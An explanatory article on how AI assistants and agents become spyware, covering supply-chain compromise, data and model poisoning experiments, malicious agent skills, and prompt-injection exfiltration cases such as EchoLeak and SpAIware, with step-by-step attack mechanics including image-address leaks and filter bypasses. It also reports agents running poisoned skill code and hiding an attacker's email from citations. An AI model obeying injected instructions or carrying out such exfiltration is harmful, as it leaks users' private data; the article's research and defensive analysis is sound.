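# Hacked AI tools and enterprise AI products used as spyware

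## How AI products are built and the two threats to their users

Enterprise AI products are programs that let an organisation's staff use a language model (software that generates text in reply to text) on the organisation's own mail, documents and code. They include chat assistants in office suites, coding assistants, meeting note-takers, and programs employers use to record and score activity on work computers. All of them need wide access to work. For example, an assistant has to open a mailbox to summarise it, and a program that scores an employee's day needs a record of what the employee did.

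People can turn that access against the user in two ways. A compromise happens when an outsider gains control of an AI product, or of a part or account it depends on. For example, a thief might steal a developer's password and ship a version of a coding assistant that copies its users' files. Repurposing is the use of an uncompromised commercial product for covert surveillance that it wasn't sold for and that nobody authorised. A man who secretly installs an office screen recorder on his wife's laptop repurposes it, even though the recorder works exactly as its maker designed it. Either method can turn a product into spyware, which is software that records a person or device and sends the record to someone else without the person's knowledge.

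### One request through an enterprise assistant

Suppose an employee called Dana asks her company's assistant to summarise a supplier's message about a late delivery and draft a reply. She types into a browser extension or a desktop app on her work laptop. An extension with broad permissions can read the pages open in her browser, including pages unrelated to the assistant, and it keeps the token that shows she has signed in. That token is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or program. Anyone who copies it can usually act as Dana until it expires, even without her password.

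The assistant next looks for the supplier's messages. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, does this by searching the user's mail, chats and documents. It adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and returns the reply to the app. Microsoft calls this grounding, which its *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* explains as connecting a response to real information, including any files, images or links the user attaches. According to Microsoft, Copilot reads only what the signed-in user may read, and it stores the exchange in the user's chat history. The permission limit stops Dana from using Copilot to read colleagues' files that she may not open, but it does much less against an intruder who has got past the sign-in checks and is working as her, because the assistant will find for him anything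 she may open. The chat history also shows him what she has been asking about.

An assistant from another vendor commonly connects to the mail system through an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one service act inside a user's account at another without the password. If Dana clicks "Allow" once, a note-taking service can still read her calendar the next month. The vendor's servers store a credential for her account and for the account of every other customer who clicked "Allow".

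If the assistant also sends the reply, it is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or reading mail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by six security agencies from five countries, describes such a system as a language model plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent reads whatever its tools return and uses whatever keys they need. Organisations often grant agents too much access, and the agencies give two examples, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

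Agents acquire new abilities from skills, which are installable folders of instructions and code. A skill might teach an agent how the company lays out its expense claims and include a script that fills in the form. The script typically runs with the agent's permissions. Many tools arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server lists each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, notes that the model takes in the description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model before the tool has done anything.

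An AI gateway often sits between the agent and the model. It is a program that passes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and holds the keys for all of them; LiteLLM is a widely used example. Developers use gateways to manage keys, cut costs and switch to a second model when the first fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Dana's software has only a key to the gateway. The gateway checks that key, picks one of the organisation's accounts at a provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request.

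It also sees everything. The encrypted connection from Dana's laptop ends at the gateway, which opens a new one to the provider, and in between the whole exchange exists there as plain text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, list what a malicious operator can do from that position:

- rewrite an instruction to a tool on its way back from the model, so that the user's machine runs a command the model never produced;
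- replace the name of a software package in an installation step with a lookalike;
- do either of these only on a chosen trigger, such as a keyword or a request count, so that an auditor's test requests come back clean;
- copy any credentials that pass through.

All four attacks worked against an ordinary gateway in their tests but failed against a redesigned one, in which a sealed region of the processor handles the text and Dana's software verifies the code in that region before releasing the request. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* summarises measurements by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious gateways in actual use. Xie and colleagues assume that the operator is malicious, but an intruder who takes over an honest operator's gateway is in the same position and also gets the organisation's provider keys.

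The model provider is the last to receive the grounded prompt, which includes the supplier's emails. It identifies the customer by the key the gateway attached. It normally has no credential for Dana's mailbox, unless the prompt happens to contain one. Its answer then travels back through the same parts, each of which can read or alter it, as it could the prompt.

### How a compromise proceeds

Attackers differ in what they want. Criminals want things they can sell or spend, such as passwords, provider keys and payment approvals. A state service may target a single ministry or journalist and be willing to wait. Insiders already have some access and want more. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs security patches has broad rights over every company computer. An employee asks it to apply a patch and also to tidy up the firewall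 logs. The agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs, and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to delete them.

The choice of defence depends more on the attacker's position than on his motives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes an outsider who can only place content where the agent will find it, a person with legitimate but limited access, and someone who can tamper with the parts others use to build the system. Those parts make up the supply chain, which is all the code, models, data, services and accounts that go into a finished product. For Dana's assistant, they are its packages, model, skills and gateway, and the cloud accounts they run under. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in several other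 countries, groups the parts of the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services.

Packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, are the most familiar way in for an attacker. Developers install them from a registry, a public site that hosts packages, models or skills. PyPI hosts packages for Python, npm hosts them for JavaScript, and Hugging Face hosts models. An attacker can publish a package under a name one letter away from a popular one, or take over the account of someone who maintains the popular one. The attacker can also target the release pipeline, the automated system that builds, signs and publishes new versions of a program. In a typical project, a developer approves a change and the pipeline uploads the new version some minutes later with its own publishing key, so an attacker who controls the pipeline doesn't need the developer's password.

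Some model file formats can carry executable code as well as the model's numbers, and that code runs when a user loads the file. This entry point is less obvious because people tend to think of a model as only numbers. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which such files repeatedly got past the security checks on popular sharing platforms. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For instance, a coding model might write sound code until a comment in the code it is working on contains a certain phrase. A scanner that searches a model file for malicious code will not find this kind of backdoor, because the behaviour is in the numbers. Skills pose both problems, since the folder holds code that a scanner can inspect and plain-English instructions that it may not be able to interpret.

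Other attackers target credentials and accounts rather than the software itself. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers steal these when organisations never change them, share one among several agents or store them carelessly. A vendor's account is more useful to an attacker than a single user's because it gives access to the OAuth grants and stored data of all the vendor's customers. NCSC-NZ says AI services attract intruders because they collect and keep large amounts of personal and sensitive material.

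The last entry point, prompt injection, requires no break-in. An attacker places text in material an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. The supplier's email to Dana might end with a request, in white letters on a white background, to forward her last ten messages to an outside address. Chu traces this weakness to an inverted order of authority. An agent should rank its developer first, then the organisation that operates it, then the user, and text from the outside world last. But most agents add the output of their tools to their working context without marking where it came from, so the least trustworthy source ends up with the authority of the most trustworthy.

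After getting in, an attacker tends to steal credentials, use them to spread to other systems, and then copy data, move money or stay to watch. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an invented company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent access to finance systems, mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. He changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name. The guidance calls this a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that does what someone with low privileges wants.

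Real cases can skip steps. Chu cites an MCP server for the email service Postmark that added a BCC recipient to outgoing messages, so a stranger received users' mail for an extended period before anyone noticed. The server fits the definition of spyware exactly, but it did not need to steal a password or spread to other machines because it already handled the mail.

### What each layer takes on trust

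Chu's survey, which covers research up to April 2026, maps these entry points more systematically. It divides an agent into seven layers and defines each by what that layer accepts without verification.

| Layer | What it takes on trust | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The model's trained weights | A backdoor in a downloaded model |
| Cognitive | The model's own chain of reasoning | A planted false premise that diverts the plan |
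| Memory | Whatever the agent retrieves from storage | A stored note that changes what it does weeks later |
| Tool execution | Tool output, as fact | An instruction hidden in an email |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents, by rank or role | One hijacked agent that passes orders to its peers |
| Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | A malicious package or tool server |
| Governance | Logs, as a faithful account of the agent's intent | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause |

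Chu concludes from this division that if a defence checks only material from one layer, and an attack places its payload only in another, the defence detects the attack no more often than chance or other safeguards would without it. This follows almost directly from the premises, since the layers by definition have no material in common. Actual attacks often leave traces in several places. A malicious package that steals keys belongs to the ecosystem layer, but it also makes network connections that an ordinary firewall might catch. The result is still useful for planning, because it shows that filtering the text that goes into an assistant does nothing about the packages used to build it.

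The survey also measures where researchers have looked, by sorting 116 papers into layers and into four classes based on the delay between planting an attack and its effect. Some papers count more than once, which gives 144 entries. Of these, 32 concern the foundation layer, 27 concern tool execution, and 12 concern the ecosystem layer, which includes hijacked packages and tool servers. Nine entries, or 6.3 per cent, fall in both the top three layers and the two slowest classes. Chu calls the threats in this group the most severe, but a count of papers cannot support that judgement by itself. Chu sorted the papers alone, with no second reader, and claims accuracy only to within plus or minus one for each cell of the table. The search also left out most hacker conference talks and company advisories, where much supply-chain work appears, so the ecosystem layer may be less neglected than the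 figures suggest.

### Why trust passes down the chain

Dana trusts her AI assistant because her employer chose it, and her employer trusts the vendor. The vendor's developers built the assistant with software packages that depend on other packages, and an update to any of them may run on Dana's laptop or on a server that holds her mail. Her security therefore depends on everyone who can publish an update to the assistant or to any of these packages, including people the vendor has never heard of. Anyone who steals their passwords could publish an update too.

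A product might have 200 packages, each with two people who can publish new versions. If each of those 400 accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over by an attacker in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. These inputs are made up, and real accounts neither carry equal risks nor fail independently. But even a buyer who vets the vendor carefully has checked only one publisher out of several hundred.

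Checksums and digital signatures confirm that a downloaded file arrived as the publisher sent it. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes, and a digital signature ties the file to whoever signed it. NCSC-NZ notes, in its advice on training data, that these checks do not cover anything that happened to the data before it was published, and the same is true of code. If someone steals a publisher's account and uses it to release a malicious file, the file will still match its published checksum.

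Two newer practices are meant to address that gap. Provenance is signed evidence of which source code and pipeline produced a release, such as a record that the project's own build system built version 2.1 from a particular revision of the code. A thief who uploads a file from his own laptop can't provide this record, but one who has taken over the pipeline can get a genuine one. A cooldown is a rule that new versions are installed only after they have been public for a set time. A company that waits seven days avoids a malicious release that the registry removes after two. The wait doesn't help if the malicious code stays dormant for a month, and it also delays urgent fixes by seven days.

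### Repurposing and the idea of dual use

None of these checks helps against repurposing, because the product is genuine and its signature is valid. Chu's scheme is relevant only in that it lists the operator, the organisation that runs the system and sets its logging policy, among the six kinds of actor whose honesty an agent depends on. Repurposing usually starts with the operator or someone who has taken over that role.

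Research on domestic abuse gives the clearest account of the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues, in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), searched the web and app stores for software that abusers could use to spy on a partner and found several hundred such apps. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, which have a legitimate purpose, such as child safety or recovery of a stolen phone, but also work for spying. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) gives the standard example of an app for finding a lost phone, which works equally well for tracking the person carrying it. It also credits Chatterjee and colleagues with explaining why antivirus and anti-spyware tools are not enough. The lost-phone app shows the difficulty, since its file is identical on a victim's phone and on the phone of someone who wanted it there.

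*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to 15 languages and 27 countries. Counts of the dual-use apps it found differ. *Thwart Me If You Can* reports 854 out of more than 51,000 apps collected, while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) reports 3,988 out of 51,868. The gap may come from different stages of filtering, and it suggests that "dual-use" has no clear boundary that a program could detect.

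These studies concern phones and couples, so applying them to offices is partly an analogy, though a close one. Chatterjee and colleagues also examined 23 apps from outside the official stores. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* reports that many of these were sold for monitoring children or tracking subordinates. Workplace monitoring software, such as Teramind, is the same kind of product at a larger scale. Employers install it to record what staff do on work computers. It commonly offers a stealth mode, an installation option that hides the software from the person at the computer. Dana would see no icon and no entry in her list of programs. An honest employer might choose stealth mode to stop staff from switching the recorder off. A meeting note-taker also has a double use, because the host can leave it running without telling anyone on the call.

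Whether a given installation is surveillance depends on who controls the account that receives the recordings, who owns the device, who knows about the recording, and what the software records, so it cannot be determined from the code alone. These circumstances distinguish four cases that reports of "AI spyware" often treat as one.

| Case | Who controls the account | Who owns the device | Who knows | What the software records |
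|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal installs the product | The criminal | The victim or the victim's employer | Only the criminal | Anything the product can capture |
| An employer exceeds what it told staff | The employer | Usually the employer, sometimes the employee | Staff know of some monitoring | More than the notice describes, for instance private messages |
| The vendor collects or shares more than it says | The customer, with the vendor behind it | The customer or its staff | The vendor | Prompts, recordings or usage data that leave for the vendor or its partners |
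| A state uses a commercial service | An agency or its contractor | Often there is no device to speak of | The agency, and perhaps the vendor | Calls, images, posts or locations, often in bulk |

The cases call for different remedies. A company can block a criminal's installation by controlling which programs run on its machines, but this does not stop an employer that approves the program itself. Only an outside examination of network traffic or contracts is likely to expose misuse by a vendor. The vocabulary fits the state case somewhat loosely, because an agency may use a commercial service to analyse surveillance data that it gathered by other means. This is still repurposing if the service's terms forbid it and the people concerned do not know, but the product is spyware only if it does the recording.

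Disclosed monitoring becomes spyware when it goes beyond what the person knows about. This test applies to each kind of data separately. If Dana's employer tells her that it logs the websites she visits, but the software also records her microphone, the web log is disclosed monitoring and the audio is spyware, even though the same program collects both. She would hardly learn about the recording from a handbook sentence that the company "may monitor its systems". The recipient matters too, because she may know that her manager sees the web log but not that the software vendor does. The company's ownership of the laptop doesn't change the test.

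One objection to this definition is that it excludes software used on people who know about the monitoring but have no real power to refuse it, such as an employee who needs the job or a partner who is afraid, however oppressive the software may be. Another is that it can include too much, since a crash report containing a fragment of someone's document is a record sent without the person's knowledge. Both objections are right, and they are reasons to ask separately whether surveillance is covert, whether it is lawful and whether it does harm. Of the three, covertness is the one an investigator can most often establish from the software and the paperwork.

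A single product can also pose both threats. A monitoring system collects the screens and messages of an entire workforce in one place, so a thief who breaks into it can take them all without installing anything on anyone's computer. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* notes that researchers have repeatedly found security flaws and data protection failures in such apps.

Evidence about these threats comes in several forms, which support different kinds of claims. A controlled experiment can show that an attack works, and how often under the chosen conditions, but not whether anyone uses it. A researcher's demonstration proves that one version of one product was vulnerable. Registry counts measure how much malicious material was published and caught, which is a poor guide to how many people installed it. Case reports establish that harm occurred, but they usually come from the victim or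 a security company with products to sell, and they omit attacks that nobody noticed. An audit can show what a product collects on a test machine, but seldom what the customer or the vendor does with the data.

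## Experiments with poisoned training data, model files and agent skills

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of which developers copy from the public web. Anyone who publishes there can therefore try to plant documents that train a model to do something its developer doesn't want. Security researchers call this data poisoning. To create a backdoor, an attacker writes many documents in which a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, comes just before the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on them learns to produce that behaviour when the trigger appears.

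Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That would protect large models, because they train on more text. If the attacker needed 0.1 per cent of the data, that would be 12 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a 12-billion-token collection, but 260 million in a 260-billion-token collection, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

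### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conducted the study jointly with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They assumed an attacker who could add documents with any content to the training data but could change nothing else. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

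A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, then produces gibberish. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Text is visibly degraded when perplexity rises by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

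The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The standard training set had 20 tokens per parameter. For the smallest model that is 12 billion tokens, of which about one in 29,000 was poisoned. For the largest it is 260 billion, of which about one in 619,000 was poisoned. The attack still worked even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. A likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The effect did vary between models. With 250 documents, charts published by Anthropic show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others.

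The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but not data theft. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a raw model, before the post-training that turns it into an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment on a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that none of this proves 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and Anthropic also calls the question open. The number of documents needed is probably not constant either, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and as training proceeds.

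### A backdoor that runs a command

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning the models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues asked whether an outsider could plant a harmful action through web documents alone. They assumed an attacker who could supply up to 0.1 per cent of the raw training text and knew nothing about the model, its later training or the program around it. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Three further stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer.

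The planted action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same command could install any software, including spyware. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing a target company's name, which the victim's own request would supply.

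Hu and colleagues used about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. With the folder path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model produced it on only 10.5 per cent. Clean training didn't remove the backdoor. Its first stage made the backdoor work, because the raw model had not yet learned the chat format in which agents receive requests. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

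The results depended heavily on how the poisoned text was written. The 92.7 per cent result came from documents that stated the rule as fact, like a technical note. Imitation chat transcripts that acted out the rule produced 3.2 per cent. Defenders would also find the technical notes harder to filter out, because they look ordinary.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a score of 92.7 per cent would need a success rate of only about 8 per cent on each attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That argument is reasonable for a busy agent but weaker if the agent rarely meets the trigger.

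The headline result also took far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of these short documents. In a separate run, the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The rare string then worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent in a similar run with the full amount. This was a single training run, and the researchers did not test the more effective folder-path trigger with so little poison. Still, the result suggests that a command is much harder to plant than gibberish. Success rose with model size throughout, and Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

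### Getting the documents into the training set

Both experiments put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them past the web crawler, the text extractor and the developer's quality filters. Anthropic largely accepts this objection, but says attackers were always limited mainly by access, more than by the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It gives this as a reason why publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. The low count of 250 documents is also less alarming if writing them was never the main difficulty.

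In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is for an attacker to get text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced existing comments with their own text in copies of the pages. The text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the replacements, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents (the paper's range is 100,000 to a million), which automated commenting software can do.

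The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their test did not account for spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page. They also tested only one set of filters. Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a further test, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims in place. The 250-document attack in its original form would therefore fail against such a developer. The plain prose that Hu and colleagues used might work better, though neither team checked.

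The two teams' results also seem to conflict on what survives post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over its rival. In the largest, the poison shifted preferences by 19 percentage points before instruction tuning and by 2.6 points after it, and larger models kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The results may differ because the teams studied different behaviours. Ordinary chat training can correct a general bias but rarely includes the trigger that would expose a backdoor.

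### Model files that run code when loaded

Many models built with PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit, have been saved with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and one kind of instruction calls a function by name. That function might rebuild a table of numbers, but an attacker can instead name one that starts another program, which then runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model.

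Safer formats don't let a model file call functions. A safetensors file contains a list of the names, shapes and positions of the model's blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers, and the loader only copies the numbers into memory. By default, recent versions of PyTorch also reject pickle instructions outside a short approved list. Neither change helps if a model comes with separate Python code that the user agrees to run, or if the backdoor is in the numbers, as in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

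Scanners for model files typically check a file's instructions against a list of dangerous functions. Python and its add-on packages contain many functions that can start a program indirectly, so such a list is never complete. Scanners can also miss malicious instructions in damaged files. A loader carries out instructions as it reads them, so it may run malicious ones at the start of a file before it reaches the damage, while a scanner that expects a complete file may stop with an error. These weaknesses are consistent with the failed platform checks that New Zealand's guidance describes, and they are a reason to choose a format that can't run code rather than rely on a scanner to catch malicious files.

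### Harmful examples in a skill's documentation

A skill can cause harm through ordinary documentation, because an agent reads it as guidance and writes code from it. For example, a skill for processing PDF files might include sample code that extracts the text but also sends the computer's stored passwords to an outside address, under a comment about routine logging. When a user asks the agent to process a PDF, the agent may copy the sample into its own program and run it. The skill contains no instruction to steal anything, so there is no suspicious command for the agent's safety training to catch.

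Qu, Deng and colleagues tested malicious skills on coding agents in April 2026 (*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*). They assumed an attacker who could only publish a skill. They wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a language model to expand the set to 1,070. Almost half of these tampered with the sources from which a computer installs packages. They ran every skill on eight combinations of agent program and model, for a total of 8,560 trials.

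| Agent program and model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Trial failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
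| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline range of 11.6 to 33.5 per cent includes cases in which the agent wrote harmful code but didn't run it. Counting only code that ran, the range is 2.3 to 27.1 per cent. For comparison, the researchers gave the agent the harmful step as an explicit instruction. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of these instructions in 1,070 trials.

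Technical failures make the true rate uncertain for two of the combinations. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 completed only 380 trials and ran the harmful code in 273 of them, or 72 per cent. If the failures were unrelated to the poison, this combination was by far the most vulnerable, and the published rate of 25.5 per cent is much too low.

The results depended on the agent program as well as the model. GLM-4.7 ran 26 of the skills' payloads under Claude Code, which has its own permission checks, and 290 under OpenHands, which relied on the model to refuse. Sonnet 4.6 ran 25 under Claude Code and 115 under OpenHands, so the checks apparently stopped a good deal of code that the model had not refused to write. Qu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such checks are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet refused under Claude Code ran under OpenHands.

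Short, ordinary-looking payloads worked best. The only skill whose code ran on all three models under Claude Code was a nine-line script that added the attacker's server to the computer's package sources. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain folders, may not stop this kind of change. Codex wrote several such settings files without breaking its sandbox's rules, because settings files belong in a project folder. The files stay there and redirect later installations. The agents' developers confirmed four vulnerabilities that the team reported, and fixed two.

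Every trial began with the poisoned skill already loaded and used the same form of request, which told the agent to apply the skill. Qu and colleagues defend loading the skill in advance by noting that one public marketplace lists more than 631,000 skills with no mandatory security review, and that malicious skill content has already reached agents through trusted channels. These facts make it plausible that an agent would load a poisoned skill, but they don't show how often this happens, which the researchers leave to later work.

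### How a skill gets admitted, found and chosen

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent, and changed only the text of each skill's main file. They assumed an attacker who could publish and edit their own skills but had no control over the registry, the agent or what users asked for.

An agent often chooses between skills that do the same job by reading their descriptions. The researchers made copies of each skill and added one sentence to each copy's description, such as a claim that the skill was the most capable, the most trustworthy or the most actively maintained. They then had agents choose between the original and one copy. The four models tested, including GPT-5, made 2,000 choices each and picked the copy 77.6 per cent of the time on average, where chance would be 50 per cent. A real registry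 would offer more than two candidates, so the size of the added sentence's effect there is unknown.

A skill also has to appear in the search results. Registries commonly rank skills by how closely their text matches a query. Adding about 20 tokens of text, chosen by trial and error to improve the match, put a skill in the top ten of its category in 80 per cent of cases. Counting downloads in the ranking as well offered some protection. A doctored skill with no downloads beat its rival in 94 per cent of cases at launch, but in only 40 per cent an hour later.

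To test whether malicious skills would be admitted, the team built a local copy of ClawHub's vetting process and submitted 94 skills, each with one openly malicious instruction. The process flagged them all, but it labelled about 30 "suspicious" rather than "malicious", and a registry that blocks only skills labelled "malicious" would have let those through with a warning. Rewording the instructions in bland office language raised the share that escaped blocking from 32 to 74 per cent. All of the skills escaped blocking when the instruction came after the part of the file that the reviewing model read.

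These results undercut much of the objection to the April paper, since a poisoned skill can plausibly pass each step that Qu and colleagues assumed it would. Multiplying the percentages wouldn't give a meaningful overall success rate, because the two teams used different skills and models, and Saha and colleagues tested each step separately. The malicious skills already found in public registries also show that an attacker can publish hundreds and needs only a few to get through.

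## Researchers' demonstrations of assistants made to leak data

Prompt injection can make an assistant collect its user's private information and send it to an attacker, even if nobody has tampered with the assistant's model, skills or code. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on many well-known assistants. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone.

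### Three conditions for data theft

Willison, a programmer who was among those who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argues that this kind of theft needs three conditions at once:

- the assistant reads text that an outsider wrote;
- it can reach private data;
- it can send something out.

Dana's assistant meets all three when it summarises the supplier's email. If it read only messages from her colleagues, the supplier couldn't give it instructions. If it could open only the supplier's email, there would be nothing worth stealing. If it couldn't send anything out, hidden text in the email might still distort her summary, but her data would stay inside the company.

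Removing a condition matters because, as Willison notes, nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore an outsider's instructions. Filters and extra training make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. The first two conditions are hard to give up, since an assistant that can't read incoming mail or company files is not much use, although limiting an agent's permissions can reduce what it reaches. Vendors therefore tend to block the ways an assistant can send data out.

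That is harder than it sounds, because any web request can carry data. To show a picture from another site, a browser sends that site the picture's full address, and the site's server records it. If an assistant writes an image address that ends in Dana's password, whoever runs the server receives the password as soon as her browser loads the picture, which can be invisible. A link also works, but only if she clicks it.

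### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like instructions to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
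2. The message is long and repeats the same instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as leave and the induction of new staff. Aim Labs assumed that Copilot splits long messages into pieces before searching them, which would give the attacker many chances to match a later question.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieves the attacker's text along with genuine documents, and the model follows the instruction to pick out the most sensitive item and put it in an image address.
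4. Copilot normally strips outside links and images from its answers, but it doesn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. The browser will load images only from a list of approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address on a visitor's behalf, so it passes the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction that its "recipient" should, for compliance reasons, never mention the email, and Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. In all, four safeguards failed: the injection filter, the link removal, the list of approved sites and the citations.

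Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the attack could take data only if the victim asked Copilot a relevant question. It could then take anything in the model's context, meaning the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. It did not give the attacker unrestricted access to the mailbox.

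Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, Ravia reports, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the attack, also records no use by real attackers.

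### SpAIware and false memories

EchoLeak depended on Copilot finding the email again each time. In September 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated a more durable attack in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red. ChatGPT had recently gained a memory, which stores notes about the user and adds them to every new conversation. In the demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT's Mac app to look at a web page. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT store a false note directing it to end its replies with an invisible image whose address contained the user's latest message and ChatGPT's answer.

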